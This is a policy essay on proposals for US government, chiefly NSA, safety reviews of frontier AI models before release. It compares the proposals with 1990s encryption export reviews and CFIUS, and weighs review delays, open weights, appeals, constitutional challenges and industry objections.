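Unlike encryption reviewers in the 1990s, AI testers can't check a product's output against a known correct answer. They try a model on many tasks and infer what else it might do, so a poor result may only mean that they prompted it badly. Gottheimer's announcement promised the NSA "full access", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. At a minimum, testers need a version of the model without its usual refusals and enough computing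 power to test it thoroughly. They also need the finished safeguards, since customers will use the model with those in place.

Testers may not need their own copy of the weights. They could work in a secure facility, as Oracle would have done with TikTok's code. This precaution matters even more for weights than for code, because a thief who copied the weights would have nearly everything needed to run the model.

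Testers must also decide what result counts as dangerous. The 2024 bill had a sensible standard, which was how much easier it would be to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat with the model than without it. Without that comparison, a developer could fail because its model repeated information from a textbook. But measuring the difference properly may require trials with people who have the model and people who don't, which would take longer than a set of automated questions.

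The encryption reviews are a reason to give the NSA a role in testing AI, but not the only role. Exporters found its experts quick and competent, but the agency also had a stake in the outcome. It would have a different conflict of interest with AI, because a model that finds unknown software flaws threatens American networks but is also valuable to an agency that breaks into foreign ones. The NSA might want to keep such a model from the public for either reason, and an outsider could not tell which. The 2024 bill also covered more than hacking. It would have drawn staff from eight named agencies, including the Energy and Health departments, and required expertise in biotechnology and physics. Involving more agencies could cause delays, as it did for exporters when the FBI joined the encryption reviews.

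Private testers could add capacity, despite Gottheimer's doubts about them. A company pays its own CFIUS monitor, which gives the monitor a reason not to report bad news. The FRONTIER Act tries to correct this by taking away a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. In Anthropic's draft, registered evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Both rules give testers a reason to speak up that an ordinary consultant lacks. Under the 2024 bill, developers would have run a government-designed test themselves and sent in the results. That would have been cheap, but officials would have depended on the developer to try hard to find faults in its own product.

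### The cost of waiting

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in 2026 that leading models had kept their lead for a median of seven weeks. This gives a rough way to judge the proposed delays. Suppose a developer has the world's best model ready on day 0, and a rival will have a better one ready on day 49.

| Length of review | First model's release | Its lead if the rival need not wait | Its lead if the rival waits as long |
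|---|---|---|---|
| No review | Day 0 | 49 days | 49 days |
| 30 days | Day 30 | 19 days | 49 days |
| 30 days plus 30 | Day 60 | None; it comes out 11 days behind | 49 days |
| CFIUS's 45 days plus 45 plus 15 | Day 105 | None; it comes out 56 days behind | 49 days |

A delay that applies equally to all developers makes users wait but does not change the order in which models are released. It harms a developer when rivals, such as a foreign laboratory or a company below the threshold, do not have to wait. It can also harm a developer whose review takes longer than a rival's. If the NSA extended the first model's review to 60 days and cleared the rival's in 30, the first model's lead would shrink from 49 days to 19. Officials should therefore have to state a reason for an extension. Otherwise, they could unintentionally decide which company leads the market.

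The example exaggerates the loss, since not all customers change suppliers whenever a better model appears. Developers also test their models before release, and the government could do some of its work at the same time. But testers who start early may examine a model that the developer later changes. CFIUS's timetable looks unsuitable in any of these cases, because it was designed for purchases that owners may keep for decades.

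The American AI Security Act has the same default rule as License Exception ENC: if the government is late, the product may go out. The agency therefore bears the consequences of its own delay. But several developers could submit models in the same week and overwhelm a small testing staff. It would help to start the 30 days only once a submission is complete, and to let officials pause the count when a specific item is missing. The encryption rule's broader "hold without action" gives officials more discretion than they need.

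The 2024 bill required officials to finish their review within 90 days and made it a crime to knowingly deploy a prohibited model, but it did not expressly forbid release during the review. The Commerce Department could have clarified by regulation whether developers could release a model before the review ended.

### Open weights

Release by default is tolerable for a model that its developer hosts, because the developer can withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June. Nobody can withdraw weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. Those people can also train away the model's refusals, so a test of its safeguards is a poor guide to how the versions people use will behave.

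The encryption rules are a poor precedent for AI models whose weights are openly published. Since 2000 they have exempted freely published source code after a simple notice, which made sense for ciphers that mostly protect people and were already available abroad. The 2024 bill counted open release as deployment, and the FRONTIER Act treats publishing a model's weights as a substantial modification. Congress could also let officials ask a judge for more time before open weights are released, even after a missed deadline. That would further burden developers who share their work, and Chinese laboratories would continue to publish theirs. The case for it is strongest when a model is far more capable than any already available to download.

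### Conditions and criteria

Although the NSA would issue "recommendations", a developer that wanted to release its model would usually have to follow them. Earlier reviews show how such conditions grow. Officials used export approvals to obtain business plans for key recovery, and Anthropic made promises about future models to end an order that covered only two. CFIUS's duty to base its conditions on a risk analysis is a useful check, though it did not prevent a presidential veto over the location of U.S. Steel's headquarters. A similar rule could require the NSA to tie each recommendation to a danger that its tests found.

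The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers the much wider task of judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. They would have to compare, say, faster drug research with a small chance of a mass attack, and security reviewers have no special skill at this. Anthropic's draft has the opposite weakness, because a court may find it hard to call a danger "foreseeable" when the ability behind it is new. Baker Botts observes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The threshold concerns future harm, so it could still be met, but this record suggests that the department would seldom go to court.

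Someone must check that the developer keeps its promises. CFIUS has too few people to monitor its agreements, most of which never expire. Conditions on an AI developer could end when it retires the model, which would prevent a similar backlog. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have the kind of access employees have. They would resemble the security officers in CFIUS agreements but would have less reason to be loyal to the company.

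Officials can publish most of the rules without publishing the tests. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to review its thresholds every two years and publish its reasoning. The 2024 bill would have sent Congress the standards for scoring results. AI testing should avoid the problem firms faced when encryption was on the munitions list, when they could learn the criteria only by asking for permission.

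### Appeal and compensation

The 2024 bill would have given a refused developer more recourse than most inventors and exporters have had. The office would have had to explain its decision. The developer could then have asked for a second review or appealed to the commerce secretary, and each could have taken up to 90 days. A developer refused at the first review and approved at the second might have waited about 190 days, nearly four times the median lead in Epoch AI's figures. The appeal would also have stayed inside one department, much like an inventor's appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

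The Senate draft would let the company go to court, while Anthropic's would require the government to go. This mostly affects whether the model can be released while the case proceeds. A company that has to sue remains blocked during the case, but a government that has to sue must persuade a judge quickly to prevent the release. Judges are not experts in biology or hacking, and some evidence would be secret, though courts have heard secrecy-order claims in private. Requiring a court order within days would suit the rare case where the NSA and a developer flatly disagree.

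Compensation is the weakest part of the analogy. The Invention Secrecy Act provides for payment because the government suppresses an invention that may be harmless in its owner's hands. Paying a company for not selling something dangerous would be strange, and the 2024 bill did not provide for it. A developer has a better claim to compensation if officials leak its weights or use them for anything other than testing. Executive Order 14409 gives developers no enforceable right in such a case, so Congress would have to create one.

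### The constitutional questions

A rule that forbids releasing a model without approval might be a prior restraint. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that such a rule would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, since the amendment likely protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. In the Bernstein case, even the judges who protected source code declined to extend their ruling to object code, the version that only computers read, and weights look more like object code. Mark and Scher expect courts to be much harsher on any attempt to classify AI research itself.

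There are also good arguments that banning a model would restrict speech. Researchers study published weights and build on them, as programmers do with source code. People also use models to write and to find information, and Mark and Scher accept that the First Amendment likely protects what users create with them. The government can answer that it is regulating what a model enables people to do, regardless of the ideas it expresses, which is roughly the reasoning on which Philip Karn lost his case. That answer works for a review confined to weapons and cyberattacks, but it would be much weaker if reviewers began asking for changes to how a model discusses politics.

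The outcome may depend on procedure. If courts apply the *Freedman* safeguards, they will look for a short time limit, prompt judicial review and a requirement that the government start the court case. The American AI Security Act has the time limit. The Senate draft adds judicial review but leaves the company to start the case. Anthropic's draft comes closest to meeting all three requirements.

Developers could also argue that forcing them to hand over a model takes their property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires payment. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker's trade secrets were property. However, it found no taking where the company had submitted its data knowing how the government might use them, in return for permission to sell its products. That reasoning favours mandatory testing. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015),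 the court refused to apply it to raisin growers, because selling ordinary produce is not a special benefit that the government grants. A court would have to decide whether permission to sell a frontier model is such a benefit, as it was for pesticides. Evidence that a model can help make weapons would support the comparison with pesticides. A developer's case would be stronger if officials kept the weights, or used the model in their own operations, than if they only tested it on the developer's premises.

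Mark and Scher consider the due process risk negligible but advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and from when. The government could argue that a company has lost nothing if it never had permission to release its model. The company would reply, citing *Ralls*, that it already owns the model and should see the unclassified evidence before officials make it worthless. The default rule in the American AI Security Act would strengthen the company's position by creating a right to release once the deadline passed. The due process problem would be most serious with an emergency order against a model already in use, as in the FRONTIER Act, because customers would lose the model at once. The government may sometimes need to act before a hearing, but it would then owe the company a prompt one afterwards.

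### Industry's objections

The most common objection, which Trump has made repeatedly, is that delay would help China. By one estimate, recent Chinese models are only a few months behind, so a two-month delay is not trivial. Gottheimer replies that his bill is meant to let the United States "win the race the right way". A stronger reply is that a wait before release does not stop research. The developer can keep using the model to build the next one, so it loses sales and users but not necessarily its technical lead. The objection is stronger against Amodei's proposed wait on internal use, which would slow research directly. He wants to pair that wait with tighter controls on China's access to chips, chipmaking equipment and remote computing, so that American companies have time to spare. Whether this works depends on enforcement, and export controls have a mixed enforcement record.

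Giving information to the government also creates another place it can leak from. Both the FRONTIER Act and the 2024 bill would require procedures to protect trade secrets, but procedures don't guarantee secrecy. Testing on the developer's own computers is a better safeguard because it reduces how much information officials hold.

Smaller companies fear rules that only the largest can afford to follow. The spending and revenue thresholds largely address this concern, but they would miss a small laboratory with an unusually dangerous model. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a lighter penalty, the loss of federal contracts for companies that fail a review, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. But the largest technology companies depend very little on federal purchases, so some developers could refuse the review without losing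 much revenue. Gottheimer made a similar complaint about the June executive order in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), where he said its voluntary terms lacked "real teeth".

Companies that operate nationally also want one federal rule instead of many state ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an early House draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, but by the end of November Amodei was asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed. Trahan's outline of November 19 takes the same approach, and Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stops states from exceeding federal standards. If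 Congress adopts this approach, a developer could pass the federal test and still have to satisfy a stricter one in California.
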